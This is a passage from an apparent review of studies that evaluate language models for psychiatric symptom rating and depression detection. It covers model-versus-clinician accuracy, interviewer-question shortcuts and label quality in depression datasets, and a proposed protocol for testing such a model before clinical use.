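| Present | Absent | 5 | 6 |
| Present | Not assessable | 9 | 2 |
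| Not assessable | Absent | 23 | 28 |
| Not assessable | Present | 10 | 16 |
| Total | | 84 | 69 |

Of the clinicians' 69 errors, 44 came from judging symptoms that could not be assessed from the interview. GPT-5.1 rated 37 symptoms "not assessable" that the panel had been able to assess, while the clinicians did this with only five.

Lenz and colleagues suggest that the model applies a stricter standard of evidence. The table only partly supports this, because GPT-5.1 also judged 33 symptoms that the panel had left open. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.1 used "not assessable" about 70 times and the panel roughly 66 times, but both used it for the same symptom only about 33 times. GPT-5.1 was therefore right in about half of its abstentions and missed about half of the symptoms on which it should have abstained. The clinicians abstained about 31 times and were right in about 26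 of those cases, but they missed more than 60% of the symptoms on which they should have abstained.

### When "not assessable" is the right answer

Nine of the 100 symptoms depend on seeing the patient, including blunted affect (a reduced display of emotion), motor restlessness and mannerisms. Across the three interviews, GPT-5.1 answered "not assessable" in 17 of the 27 ratings of these symptoms (63%), while individual clinicians did so 3.9% of the time. The prompt had told the models to rely only on the text, so "not assessable" was the correct answer for most of these symptoms, but it counted as an error because the panel had watched the video. The other ten ratings are more worrying, because GPT-5.1 gave an answer even though a transcript rarely shows whether someone is restless.

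For symptoms that only the patient can report, such as hearing voices, the transcript should contain nearly everything the video does. If the psychiatrist asked about voices and the patient denied them, rating the symptom "not assessable" is a mistake. It is a fairly safe one, because the AMDP rules require somebody to ask again, but GPT-5.1's 37 needless abstentions would mean about 12 repeat questions per patient. A false "absent" takes less time but can do more harm, because the record looks complete and nobody has a reason to ask again. GPT-5.1 wrote "absent" for 23 symptoms that the panel had left open.

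Many scales have no category for symptoms the person doesn't mention, so how these are scored depends on the prompt or the model. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, applied 880 combinations of model, wording and scoring method to the same 189 research interviews and counted how many people each combination flagged as depressed. Telling the models to rate only symptoms the person explicitly reported, and to treat the rest as absent, lowered the typical share flagged by 27 percentage points compared with the other wordings. All 11 models were small open ones, so the effect may be weaker in leading models.

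Other models have erred toward finding illness. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, gave 11 open models 678 partial transcripts of interviews with young people, most of whom had mild or early psychotic symptoms. The models scored each symptom from 0 to 6 and could not abstain. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, identified 93% of the interviews that met the criteria for high risk but correctly ruled out only 58% of the others. Two experts examined the 15 scores furthest from the researchers' own. In about half, they found that the model had treated an unusual but normal experience, such as mistrust after being bullied, as a symptom. They agreed with the model on two of the 15, which suggests that the researchers had sometimes used information from outside the transcript.

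### What a transcript loses

When the nine observation symptoms are excluded, GPT-5.1's accuracy rises from 0.81 to 0.85 on depression, from 0.76 to 0.81 on mania and from 0.60 to 0.66 on schizophrenia. It got none of the nine right in the schizophrenia interview. The lack of video therefore explains some of its errors, but more than 60 of the 84 remain. No group of clinicians read the transcripts, so the experiment can't show whether the remaining errors come from the model or from other things that text leaves out, such as pauses and tone of voice. The schizophrenia interview was also the hardest for the clinicians, who had the video.

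Transcription adds errors that, unlike the artificial typos in noise experiments, would occur every day in a working system. Lenz and colleagues corrected their transcripts by hand against the recordings, which a busy clinic is unlikely to do. In *The MADRS Pipeline*, Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026) compared automatic and manual transcripts of eight interviews from drug trials and found a word overlap of 0.75 between matching utterances, where 1 means identical wording. In Lin's experiment, replacing manual transcripts with automatic ones changed 5% of the screening decisions for a typical combination of model and prompt, and 37% for the worst.

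A transcript also keeps the interviewer's questions, and programs can learn to predict the label from those instead of from the patient's answers.

### Adding the symptom definitions

Each model also rated the interviews without the AMDP definitions. If the models could already define the symptoms accurately and process the text reliably, the definitions should have made little difference or helped slightly.

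| Model | Depression, without | Depression, with | All interviews, without | All interviews, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
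| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

With the definitions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on depression fell from 0.84 to 0.68, so at least 16 of its 100 ratings changed, possibly many more. Overall, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking gained two or three points, GPT-OSS-20B gained 14 from a very low start, and the other six models lost accuracy. Eight of the ten models scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on depression without the definitions, and between 0.58 and 0.87 with them.

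It is unclear why correct information would do this. Lenz and colleagues mention long prompts, conflicts between the manual and what the models had already learned, and noise as possible explanations. The version with definitions also split the 100 symptoms into ten requests, which may itself have affected the results. With only three interviews, the table can't reliably show which model is best, but it is fair evidence that a score from one prompt doesn't carry over to another.

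Other additions to prompts have also backfired. When Zhu and colleagues inserted example cases from a psychosis manual, accuracy did not improve, and models sometimes reported symptoms that appeared in the examples but not in the interview. Even changes that add no content can matter. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the typical share of people flagged as depressed changed by 21 percentage points.

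### Scoring depression item by item

Definitions helped in a larger experiment on real patients. In *LLAMADRS*, Kebe, Girard and colleagues tested 25 open models on 541 recorded interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. A trained research assistant had scored each interview on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which rates ten symptoms from 0 to 6. A total of 20 or more out of 60 counts as at least moderate depression. The research assistants had to reach a kappa of 0.80 on practice interviews before they started.

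The researchers compared two ways of getting a total score. In one, the model read the whole transcript and gave a single number. In the other, it scored each of the ten symptoms in a separate request, and a program added up the scores. The table gives the average distance from the assistant's total.

| Model | One total score | Sum of ten item scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.6 | 4.0 |
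| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| QwQ 32B | 21.1 | 4.0 |

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If $e_i$ is the error on item $i$, then

$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{10} e_i\right| \leq \sum_{i=1}^{10} |e_i|$$

and the two sides are equal only when all the errors point the same way. Qwen2.5 72B was off by 0.74 points per item on average, so its total could have been off by 7.4. It was off by 3.8 because scores that were too high partly offset scores that were too low. QwQ's enormous improvement has another source as well. The researchers gave any unusable answer the maximum error of 60 points, and about 35 of its 541 total scores were unusable, which adds nearly 4 points to its average error.

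The two methods also differed in what the model read. To score a single item, it received the relevant passage and a full definition with descriptions of each severity level. To predict the total, it received the entire interview and only an overview of the ten items. The gain may therefore come from the shorter text or the fuller definitions as much as from adding up the item scores. The choice of method made little difference to the better models' yes-or-no answers at the cut-off of 20. Qwen2.5 72B's F1 score rose only from 0.86 to 0.87.

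Kebe and colleagues tested the prompt by removing parts of it for one model, Qwen3-Next 80B. Its average item error was 0.88 with definitions and worked examples, and 1.15 with neither. The same model family lost 13 points of accuracy when Lenz's team added definitions. However, LlamADRS presented each definition with the passage it applied to, while the AMDP experiment gave the models ten definitions and a full interview at once.

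Item-by-item scoring has not always worked better. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores for spoken accounts from 1,437 people with the speakers' own questionnaires. Llama 3.1 70B's scores correlated with the questionnaires at 0.44 when it gave one total and at 0.41 when it scored four groups of symptoms that were then added up. In Lin's study, the summed scores were higher than the direct totals in 8 of 11 models and ranked people no better.

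The type of interview may explain the difference. The assistants in LlamADRS asked about every MADRS symptom, so each item had its own answer in the transcript, whereas someone giving an open account may never mention sleep or appetite. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, a study of people at high risk of schizophrenia, fits this explanation because it found that a model usually scored symptoms better from semi-structured interviews than from open conversations. However, none of these experiments compared summed and direct scores on both kinds of interview.

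The MADRS item "apparent sadness" was hard to score even from a complete interview. It had one of the largest errors, around 1 point for the better models compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for appetite, even though the interviewers asked patients what other people had noticed about their appearance. Clinicians score this item mostly from the patient's face and posture.

### Settling disagreements between clinicians

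Because GPT-5.1 and the clinicians made different errors, Lenz and colleagues tested whether the model could break ties between clinicians. They formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same video. Paired clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of the ratings, and the researchers settled each disagreement in three ways.

| Interview | Random choice between the two | Rating from a board-certified psychiatrist | Rating from GPT-5.1 |
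|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Mania | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

When two clinicians disagree, at most one can be right and both may be wrong, so choosing between them at random scores below one half. GPT-5.1 beat random choice in all three interviews and beat the psychiatrists in two. Averaged over all ratings, its accuracy advantage over random choice is roughly seven percentage points.

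This result was calculated from existing ratings, and no clinician saw the model's answer or decided whether to trust it. The calculation also used the same interviews on which GPT-5.1 had been the best model, and there were only nine psychiatrists for depression, eight for mania and three for schizophrenia. Random choice is a weak standard because two real colleagues who disagreed would discuss the patient or ask another question. The method also uses the model only when the clinicians disagree, so it can't correct a mistake they both make. Such mistakes are likely to be common if clinicians share a habit of making judgments about things the interview didn't settle.

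Work on drug trials is a reason to be cautious about using a model to check clinicians. Fodor and colleagues at Clario used the LlamADRS prompts on 251 trial interviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B were all off by 4.0 to 4.1 points on the total score, so the proprietary models had no real advantage. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the team had trained on 1,100 scored interviews, was off by 3.0 points.

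The team then tried to detect interviews in which expert reviewers had judged the clinician's ratings unreliable. They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Comparing the clinician's scores with the reviewers' scores gave 0.70, while using RoBERTa's scores gave 0.12 and GPT-4.1's gave 0.05. Errors of 3 or 4 points are tolerable when estimating severity, but they are apparently large enough to hide the discrepancies that identify unreliable ratings.

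### Interviews that don't ask about symptoms

Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations*, tested diagnosis from much less suitable material. Despite the title, the 553 conversations were research interviews in which every participant answered the same five questions, about the previous day, a recent difficulty, how they had coped with it, another unpleasant event and a pleasant one. The reference standard came from a separate structured diagnostic interview.

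| Model | Accuracy on depression | Sensitivity | PPV (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 86.5% | 28.4% | about 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.4% | 93.8% | about 15% |

The published figures imply that 14% to 15% of participants had depression, so always answering "no" would have been right about 85% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy was barely higher than that. Llama 3 8B answered "yes" for about nine in ten people, and its PPV was no better than that of choosing people at random.

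Neither model is strong, and the printed prompt mentioned signs of "a psychiatric disorder" without naming depression, which may have confused both. But even a better model would have trouble with these transcripts, because someone can describe a hard week at work for three minutes without mentioning sleep, appetite or how long the low mood has lasted. For many of them, the accurate answer would have been that the text didn't give enough information to tell, but the prompt allowed only "yes" or "no".

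## Depression datasets: interviewer questions and self-reported labels

In three widely used depression datasets, a program can often predict the label from the interviewer's words alone. In datasets of social media posts, the labels often record something other than a clinical diagnosis.

### Three sets of interviews

DAIC-WOZ, the best known of the three datasets, contains 189 interviews in American English with US veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area. An animated interviewer called Ellie asks the questions, and a person in another room chooses her lines from a list of 191. E-DAIC has 275 interviews in the same format, but a program controls Ellie. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italians, and the interviewers were told to say as little as possible.

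| Dataset | Interviewer | People | Basis of the label "depressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | Animated, controlled by a person | 189 | At least 10 points on the PHQ-8 questionnaire |
| E-DAIC | Animated, automatic | 275 | At least 10 points on the PHQ-8 questionnaire |
| ANDROIDS | Human | 116 (64 depressed) | A clinician's diagnosis using DSM-5 |

People filling in the PHQ-8 rate how often eight symptoms of depression have bothered them over the last two weeks, each on a scale from 0 to 3. Someone who sleeps badly and feels tired nearly every day (3 points each), and who often has trouble with appetite and concentration (2 points each), scores 10 and counts as depressed. But a DSM diagnosis of depression requires low mood or loss of interest, which this person may not have. The score also can't rule out bipolar disorder or an underactive thyroid.

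*Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) treats DAIC-WOZ as a test of screening, not diagnosis. It also notes faults in the data, such as missing interviewer lines and a questionnaire score that does not match its label. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026), Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues corrected several wrong labels of this kind in E-DAIC.

ANDROIDS has stronger labels, and its controls match the depressed group in age, gender and education. But a model tested on it only has to separate depressed people from controls, which is much easier than telling depression from bipolar disorder.

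### Predicting depression from the questions

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, were the first to report that Ellie's questions reveal the label. They trained two kinds of program on 107 labeled interviews, each once on the participants' words and once on Ellie's. One was a Longformer, a version of BERT that can process long documents. The other was a graph network, which links words to the interviews they occur in and learns how strongly each word indicates depression.

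Each score below is the average of the F1 for depressed people and the F1 for controls. On the 35 development interviews, which researchers use to compare versions of a model, the Longformer scored 0.72 with the participants' words and 0.84 with Ellie's. The graph network scored 0.85 with the participants' words and 0.88 with Ellie's. When the researchers combined the two graph networks and counted a person as depressed only if both agreed, the score rose to 0.90, the highest anyone had reported for this dataset using text alone.

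Watawana's team, which includes some of the same researchers, repeated the experiment on all three datasets. The table gives the development scores.

| Dataset | Longformer: participant's words | Longformer: interviewer's words | Graph network: participant's words | Graph network: interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
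| E-DAIC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The score of 0.98 on ANDROIDS is nearly perfect, although the model used none of the patients' words. The differences on the other two datasets are only two to four points, and the interviewer's words gave a slightly lower score in one of the four comparisons.

Scores fell sharply on the official test sets, which the researchers had not used to choose their models. On DAIC-WOZ, the graph network scored 0.59 with the participants' words and 0.62 with Ellie's. The Longformer showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.68 with the participants' words and 0.53 with Ellie's. On E-DAIC, the Longformer scored 0.40 with the participants' words and 0.56 with the interviewer's. If a third of the people in a dataset are depressed, a program that always answers "not depressed" scores about 0.40, so the Longformer using participants' words was probably no better than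 that.

Some of the drop was predictable, because the researchers had tried several versions of each model and kept the one with the best development score. The DAIC-WOZ test set also has only 47 interviews, so one or two predictions could account for the graph network's three-point difference. Still, the test results make the shortcut look less powerful on DAIC-WOZ than the 2024 paper suggested. ANDROIDS has no separate test set on which to check the 0.98. Its scores are averages over five rounds, in each of which the model trained on four-fifths of the interviews and predicted the rest.

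### "Do you still go to therapy now?"

The graph network assigns each word a probability of indicating depression, so Burdisso and colleagues could trace its decisions to particular lines. When it used the participants' words, the evidence was spread over the whole interview. When it used Ellie's, the evidence came mostly from a short stretch after the halfway point, where she asks about past mental health problems. The researchers checked this by training the Longformer on only the first or second half of each interview. It scored 0.84 with the second half, the same as with the full text, and 0.60 with the first.

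The shortcut comes from Ellie's follow-up questions. She may ask anyone whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression. If they say yes, she then asks how long ago it was, whether they still go to therapy and whether it is useful. A program that sees only Ellie's lines can therefore infer the answer from what she asks next. In one interview, the graph network based its decision on just four questions and ignored "Have you been diagnosed with depression?", presumably because she also asks that of people who answer no.

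The interviewer, Ellie, has few lines, so patterns in them are easy to learn. In the training interviews, Ellie used 232 different words and the participants used 5,858. With only 30 depressed people to learn from, a program will find a reliable pattern in 232 words much sooner than in thousands.

People who have been depressed before are more likely to be depressed now, so a history of treatment is evidence of current depression. But a program that relied on Ellie's questions about treatment would tend to flag a woman who had therapy after a divorce six years ago and is now well, because Ellie would ask her about the therapy. It would tend to miss a man who has felt hopeless for two months and told nobody, because Ellie would skip those questions with him, even though he is the person a screening program is supposed to find. The program might also stop working if someone rewrote the script.

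The ANDROIDS interviewers had no such script. The graph network concentrated on questions about family, work and how the patient had spent the past week. It is less obvious why these questions would separate patients from controls, unless the interviewers spoke differently to the two groups.

The transcription may also have contributed. ANDROIDS comes without transcripts and E-DAIC with only the participants' side, so Watawana and colleagues ran a speech recognition program on the audio and treated the gaps between the participant's turns as the interviewer's speech. In a printed E-DAIC excerpt, the interviewer's lines include "Thanks for watching!", which the program probably made up during a stretch with little speech. In another, "why did you stop" appears as the participant's line. If depressed people left longer gaps, or if the two groups were recorded in rooms with different background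 noise, transcription errors could differ between the groups and help a model predict the label. Watawana and colleagues don't examine this.

### Do prompted language models use the same cue?

Both programs learned the shortcut from labeled interviews. A prompted LLM that has seen no examples from the dataset can't learn which of Ellie's lines go with which label, but it can still use what the lines mean. For example, it can infer from "Do you feel therapy is useful?" that the person has probably had therapy. Adding labeled examples to the prompt, or training the LLM further on the dataset, could also let it learn which lines go with which label.

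The most direct test is to show an LLM only the interviewer's side. Lin included this test in the experiment on depression ratings, in which the models filled in the PHQ-8 from the full dialogue, the participant's words or the interviewer's words. Different prompts changed the results so much that the choice of model and prompt may affect an LLM's score more than any single question from Ellie.

Other researchers have tried to prevent models from using the interviewer's questions as a cue. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b read an E-DAIC interview and estimated the probability of depression. A second program received only that number, so it could not learn from the wording or order of the questions. The LLM itself may still have used them, since its prompt described the text as a conversation between two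 people. If the text was the official E-DAIC transcript, though, it contained only the participant's side.

Deleting the interviewer's lines doesn't remove the person's treatment history. A participant who says "yes I do it's very useful" after a question about therapy has given nearly the same information. This doesn't show that prompted LLMs rely on the therapy questions, but a good score on DAIC-WOZ doesn't rule it out.

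Changing the interviewer would help separate the two explanations. *Dep-LLM* (2026), which tested 21 open LLMs on DAIC-WOZ, notes that replacing Ellie's human operator with a program noticeably changed the interview style and participants' behavior. A model that depends on the human operator's habits should lose accuracy on the automated interviews, but so might a model that depends on participants talking freely.

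A different leak occurs when the interviewer works through the items of a rating scale and the same interview supplies both the transcript and the correct score. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) calls this criterion contamination, because part of the answer is already in the input. Kebe's team scored MADRS interviews in this way, which is reasonable if the aim is to automate the scoring. But it doesn't show that a model could recognize depression in someone who hadn't been asked about sleep, appetite and sadness. DAIC-WOZ is less exposed to this because its labels come from a questionnaire.

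### Labels on social media posts

Social media posts don't come with a clinician's diagnosis, so researchers often label users by what they say about themselves. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used Reddit dataset from the eRisk competitions. The dataset began with 531,000 posts by 892 users, 137 of them labelled depressed. Those 137 had written something like "I was diagnosed with depression", while "I think I have depression" didn't count. The controls were random users and some people who posted in a depression forum without mentioning a diagnosis.

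Nobody checked these self-reported diagnoses against medical records. A user diagnosed at 19 may be well at 30 and still be labelled depressed, and a control user may be depressed without knowing or mentioning it. The label also applies to the user's whole posting history, including posts about football or cooking.

Forum membership is an even weaker sign of depression, because relatives, students and people who are merely sad also post in depression forums. *MATCHA* (2026), a Chinese dataset built from themed online groups, therefore required explicit evidence such as a medical diagnosis, a prescription or a hospital stay, and used an LLM to find it. In a human check of 200 posts, 95.8% of the LLM's positive labels were correct, counting only the posts on which all the reviewers agreed. The check tested whether a post met the dataset's definition, not whether the user was ill.

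Human annotators can read for meaning, but they label the post rather than its author. *The Divergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares Twitter posts by people who reported a diagnosis with posts that annotators marked as showing distress. A cheerful post by someone with depression would be labelled positive in the first set and negative in the second, while an angry post about a cancelled flight might be labelled the other way round. A model could therefore do well on one set and badly on the other without being inconsistent.

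Labeling errors also follow patterns. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) used LLM-assisted labels for posts on the social network Bluesky and found that they included too much general talk about mental health. The recurring errors involved advocacy, discussion of other people, metaphor and sarcasm. Posts such as "Check on your friends, depression is real" and "this spreadsheet is giving me depression" could mislead such a system. A model tested against these labels scores higher if it repeats the labeling model's mistakes than if it recognizes the sarcasm.

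Even clinical labels have weaknesses. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026), a review of datasets, regards clinical diagnostic tools as the most reliable source but notes that sessions often last only 15 to 20 minutes. It recommends supplementing them with self-reports, because people forget things or give answers they think are acceptable.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (Hanafi, Saad and colleagues, 2024) used only posts labeled by experts or trained annotators, avoiding labels based on forums and self-reports. The best of the 33 models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, reached 85% accuracy on some datasets. A more structured prompt raised Mixtral 8x22B's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

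### An easy comparison group

The choice of non-depressed controls can make detecting depression easier than it looks. In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025) asked GPT-4o whether posts showed depression, without giving it any examples, and it reached an F1 of 0.97. But all the non-depressed posts came from AITA, a collection of posts in which people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. These posts averaged 386 words, while the averages for the five mental health datasets ranged from 95 to 253.

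GPT-4o could therefore do well by separating stories about quarrels from posts about mental health. When the same researchers asked it to choose between depression, anxiety and PTSD, its accuracy was 65%. Most models in the experiment tended to confuse depression with anxiety. Having three options makes the second task harder, but it is also much closer to what a clinician has to do.

A fairer control group for the first task would be people who write about sadness, grief or stress but are not depressed. It would be much harder to collect, because someone would have to establish that each person is not depressed.

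### Five Russian datasets

Kuzmin, Strepetov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Detecting Mental Disorders*, compared three generations of models on five sets of Russian texts. The simplest used counts of words and grammatical features, the second were BERT and similar models, and the third were LLMs with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The researchers left out GPT-4 and Claude to avoid sending private texts to outside companies. The scores below are average F1 in percent, from the paper's 2024 version, *Mental Disorders Detection in the Era of Large Language Models*.

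| Texts | Basis of the label | Healthy / affected | Best simple model | Best BERT-type model | Best LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Clinical diagnosis of depression | 447 / 110 | 85.8 | 82.8 | 88.4 |
| Social media posts | Depression questionnaire | 135 / 89 | 52.9 | 52.7 | 66.1 |
| Letters to a friend | Anxiety questionnaire | 109 / 93 | 55.0 | 52.3 | 63.3 |
| Descriptions of a picture | Anxiety questionnaire | 101 / 89 | 46.8 | 55.1 | 71.0 |
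| Comments on COVID-19 | Anxiety questionnaire | 222 / 191 | 52.2 | 49.9 | 58.7 |

LLMs led by 6 to 16 points on the four small and noisy datasets. On the essays, simple models came within 3 points of the LLMs.

The LLMs' lead is probably smaller than it looks. The table gives the best result in each group, chosen from 35 attempts for the LLMs (seven models, each used in five ways) but only four for the BERT-type models. The test sets were also very small. The figures for the social media posts imply a test set of 45 users, and the best LLM found 9 of the 18 who were depressed. Finding one more or one fewer would have changed its sensitivity by almost 6 percentage points.

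The LLM that scored 88.4 on the essays had received further training on them. LLMs given only a prompt scored at most 68.0, almost 18 points below the simple model. The trained models may have learned real features of depressed writing that prompted LLMs miss, or they may instead have learned to recognize where the essays came from. The patients' essays came from a psychiatric research center in Moscow and the others from healthy volunteers, so any difference between the groups in age, education or writing conditions would also predict the label. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

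Models performed poorly on two of the questionnaire sets, even though the researchers had made the task easier by leaving out people with mid-range scores. In the social media set, healthy users scored 10 or less on the Beck Depression Inventory and depressed users scored at least 30. For the comments on COVID-19, the researchers dropped the middle third of anxiety scores. These comments were typically only seven words long, too short to describe most symptoms.

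### Moving to a new population or platform

Kuzmin's team then tested whether models trained on the clinical essays could detect depression in the social media posts. The seven LLMs scored between 43% and 54%, and the model that had scored 88.4% on essays scored 49.4%. Random guessing would score about 49% on this test set. BERT correctly identified 87% of the depressed users but only 30% of the healthy ones.

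A program trained on confirmed diagnoses therefore did not work on this second population. It is less clear why, because the texts differ in genre as well as in how people got their labels. An essay about oneself is one continuous text, while the social media samples are unrelated posts joined together. Kuzmin and colleagues point out that separating the two causes would require posts by people with a clinical diagnosis.

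Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, ran a larger test with four BERT-type models. They trained the models on 35,556 posts from a dataset that combined several platforms, with the labels normal, depression, anxiety and stress, and tested them on Reddit comments and tweets. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

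| Test set | AUC | Accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from the training dataset | 0.98–0.99 | 93–94% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Reddit comments | 0.64–0.69 | 75–77% | 0.30–0.33 |
| Tweets | 0.60–0.61 | 41–46% | 0.28–0.32 |

The table leaves out one of the four models, which had already been trained on the Reddit comments. The models' 75–77% accuracy on Reddit is lower than a program would get by always answering "normal", because most comments there are normal. The paper's score for such a program implies an accuracy of about 81%.

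The models were also overconfident. On the tweets, their confidence differed from their accuracy by 50 to 54 percentage points on average. They were right less than half the time, so their confidence must have been about 95%. Pall and Yadav corrected most of this gap with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This lowered the models' confidence but hardly changed their AUC, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't help a model separate depressed posts from normal ones.

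Further training on a tenth of each new test set (625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets) helped much more, raising AUC by 0.22 on average. A clinic that adopts a model from elsewhere might also gain from training it on a few hundred local examples, but those examples would need reliable labels, which are hard to collect.

The drop overstates the effect of changing platforms, because the meaning of the labels changed too. Reddit comments tagged with sadness, grief, remorse or disappointment counted as depression, and angry ones counted as stress, so a comment expressing disappointment about a film would be labelled as depression. Some of the benefit of further training may therefore have come from learning the new definitions. The texts also differed in length, with averages of 118 words for the training posts, 13.5 for the Reddit comments and 19 for the tweets. These models are much older than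 current LLMs, which were trained on a great deal of text from both platforms and might show a smaller drop.

A classifier can score well on familiar data and still make basic errors. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) describes one that recognized depressive symptoms with an average F1 of about 0.9 on its own test data. All its training sentences described symptoms, so it was never trained to recognize text without any. On Twitter, it assigned symptoms to sports banter with high confidence.

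### How common these choices are

Bleuze and colleagues reviewed 201 studies, published from 2019 to 2024, that used language models to detect mental health conditions in real texts. Of these, 74% dealt with depression and 66% used social media or online forums. Studies without a medically affiliated author relied on social media significantly more often. In 68% of all the studies, the researchers used their own method of labeling or didn't explain how they got the labels. Only 17 studies (8.5%) stated that trained clinicians had provided the labels.

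The reviewers found no study that described a rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting. Most papers (82%) mentioned bias or clinical usefulness, but often discussed technical matters such as having too few examples of one class. Only 38 of the 201 papers questioned whether their labels were a valid sign of the condition. Only 43 reported any demographic information about the people who wrote the texts, so readers of the rest can't tell how well the results might apply to older people, for example.

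One reviewer extracted nearly all the data, so some of the review's counts may be slightly off. The review defines "large language model" broadly enough to include BERT, which appeared in 62% of the studies, while GPT-4 appeared in 5%. The review is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of current LLMs, but its criticisms of the labels apply to any newer model tested on the same datasets.

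## Testing a diagnostic model before clinical use

Most experiments so far have tested models on whatever texts the researchers could get. But a clinic needs to know how often one particular tool will mislead its clinicians about their own patients. It can find out by combining the methods of those experiments, although no official standard prescribes the exact sequence described here.

### Texts and labels

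Suppose a psychiatric clinic asks new adult patients to describe their problem in a few hundred words before the first appointment. It wants an LLM to read each text and give the psychiatrist a list of possible diagnoses. The testers first write down who writes the text, who reads the answer, what that person may do with it, and which errors would do the most harm. They also set the pass marks before anyone sees a result. A tool that passes would still need separate testing before it was used to screen the public, where far fewer people are ill and its positive predictive value would be much lower.

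The testers then collect texts like those the tool will receive. They take every intake text from three consecutive months, with the patients' consent, so that they aren't tempted to pick clear ones. They keep incomplete and confusing texts, unlike Sun's team, which excluded 23% of hospital records. They also keep the collection off the internet so that no model can train on it, and set aside a part that nobody uses to adjust the prompt.

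At least three clinicians read each text independently, without seeing the model's answer. Each lists every diagnosis the text supports, or records that it contains too little information to decide. These labels show what a careful reader could conclude from the text alone. A structured interview with the same patients shows what they actually have, which may be different. If a patient never mentions an old manic episode, a model that answers "depression" matches the clinicians' labels but is wrong about the patient. The remedy is to add a question about mania to the form rather than look for a better model.

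### Changes to the text

Before altering the texts, the testers submit each one several times, at the settings the clinic will use, to measure how much the model's answers vary between runs. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how rewording general knowledge, reasoning and coding questions affects models, but they ran each version only once. Some of the effect they measured may be random variation, so they call their estimate of the effect of wording an upper bound.

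The testers then make several kinds of change, each of which has its own correct response.

| Change to the text | Correct response | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same text again) | Same diagnoses | Run-to-run variation |
| Typos, slang, a different tone or a digression | Same diagnoses | Sensitivity to noise |
| A different race, income or other detail that has no bearing on the case | Same diagnoses | Demographic bias |
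| Removing a fact that doesn't affect the diagnosis | Same diagnoses | Needless abstention |
| Removing a deciding fact | A longer list, or abstention | Premature diagnosis |
| Reversing a deciding fact | A different diagnosis | Ignoring the fact |

Removing or reversing a deciding fact also exposes a program that passes every noise test because it always gives the same answer.

Tests that remove facts from a text need a control, because a cautious model might abstain whenever a text becomes shorter. One control is to delete a fact that shouldn't change the diagnosis, such as poor appetite from a list of seven symptoms of depression. Clinicians also compare each altered text with its original and relabel the pair if the rewrite accidentally changed a clinical fact.

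### A worked example

Suppose the clinic has 400 texts from 400 patients and adds typos to each. The model was right about 280 of the originals.

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 250 | 30 |
| Wrong on the original | 12 | 108 |

The number of right answers falls from 280 to 262, so accuracy drops 4.5 points, from 70% to 65.5%. But the answers for 42 patients (10.5%) change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flip rate is at least 10.5%, because some of the 108 patients with two wrong answers may have received two different ones.

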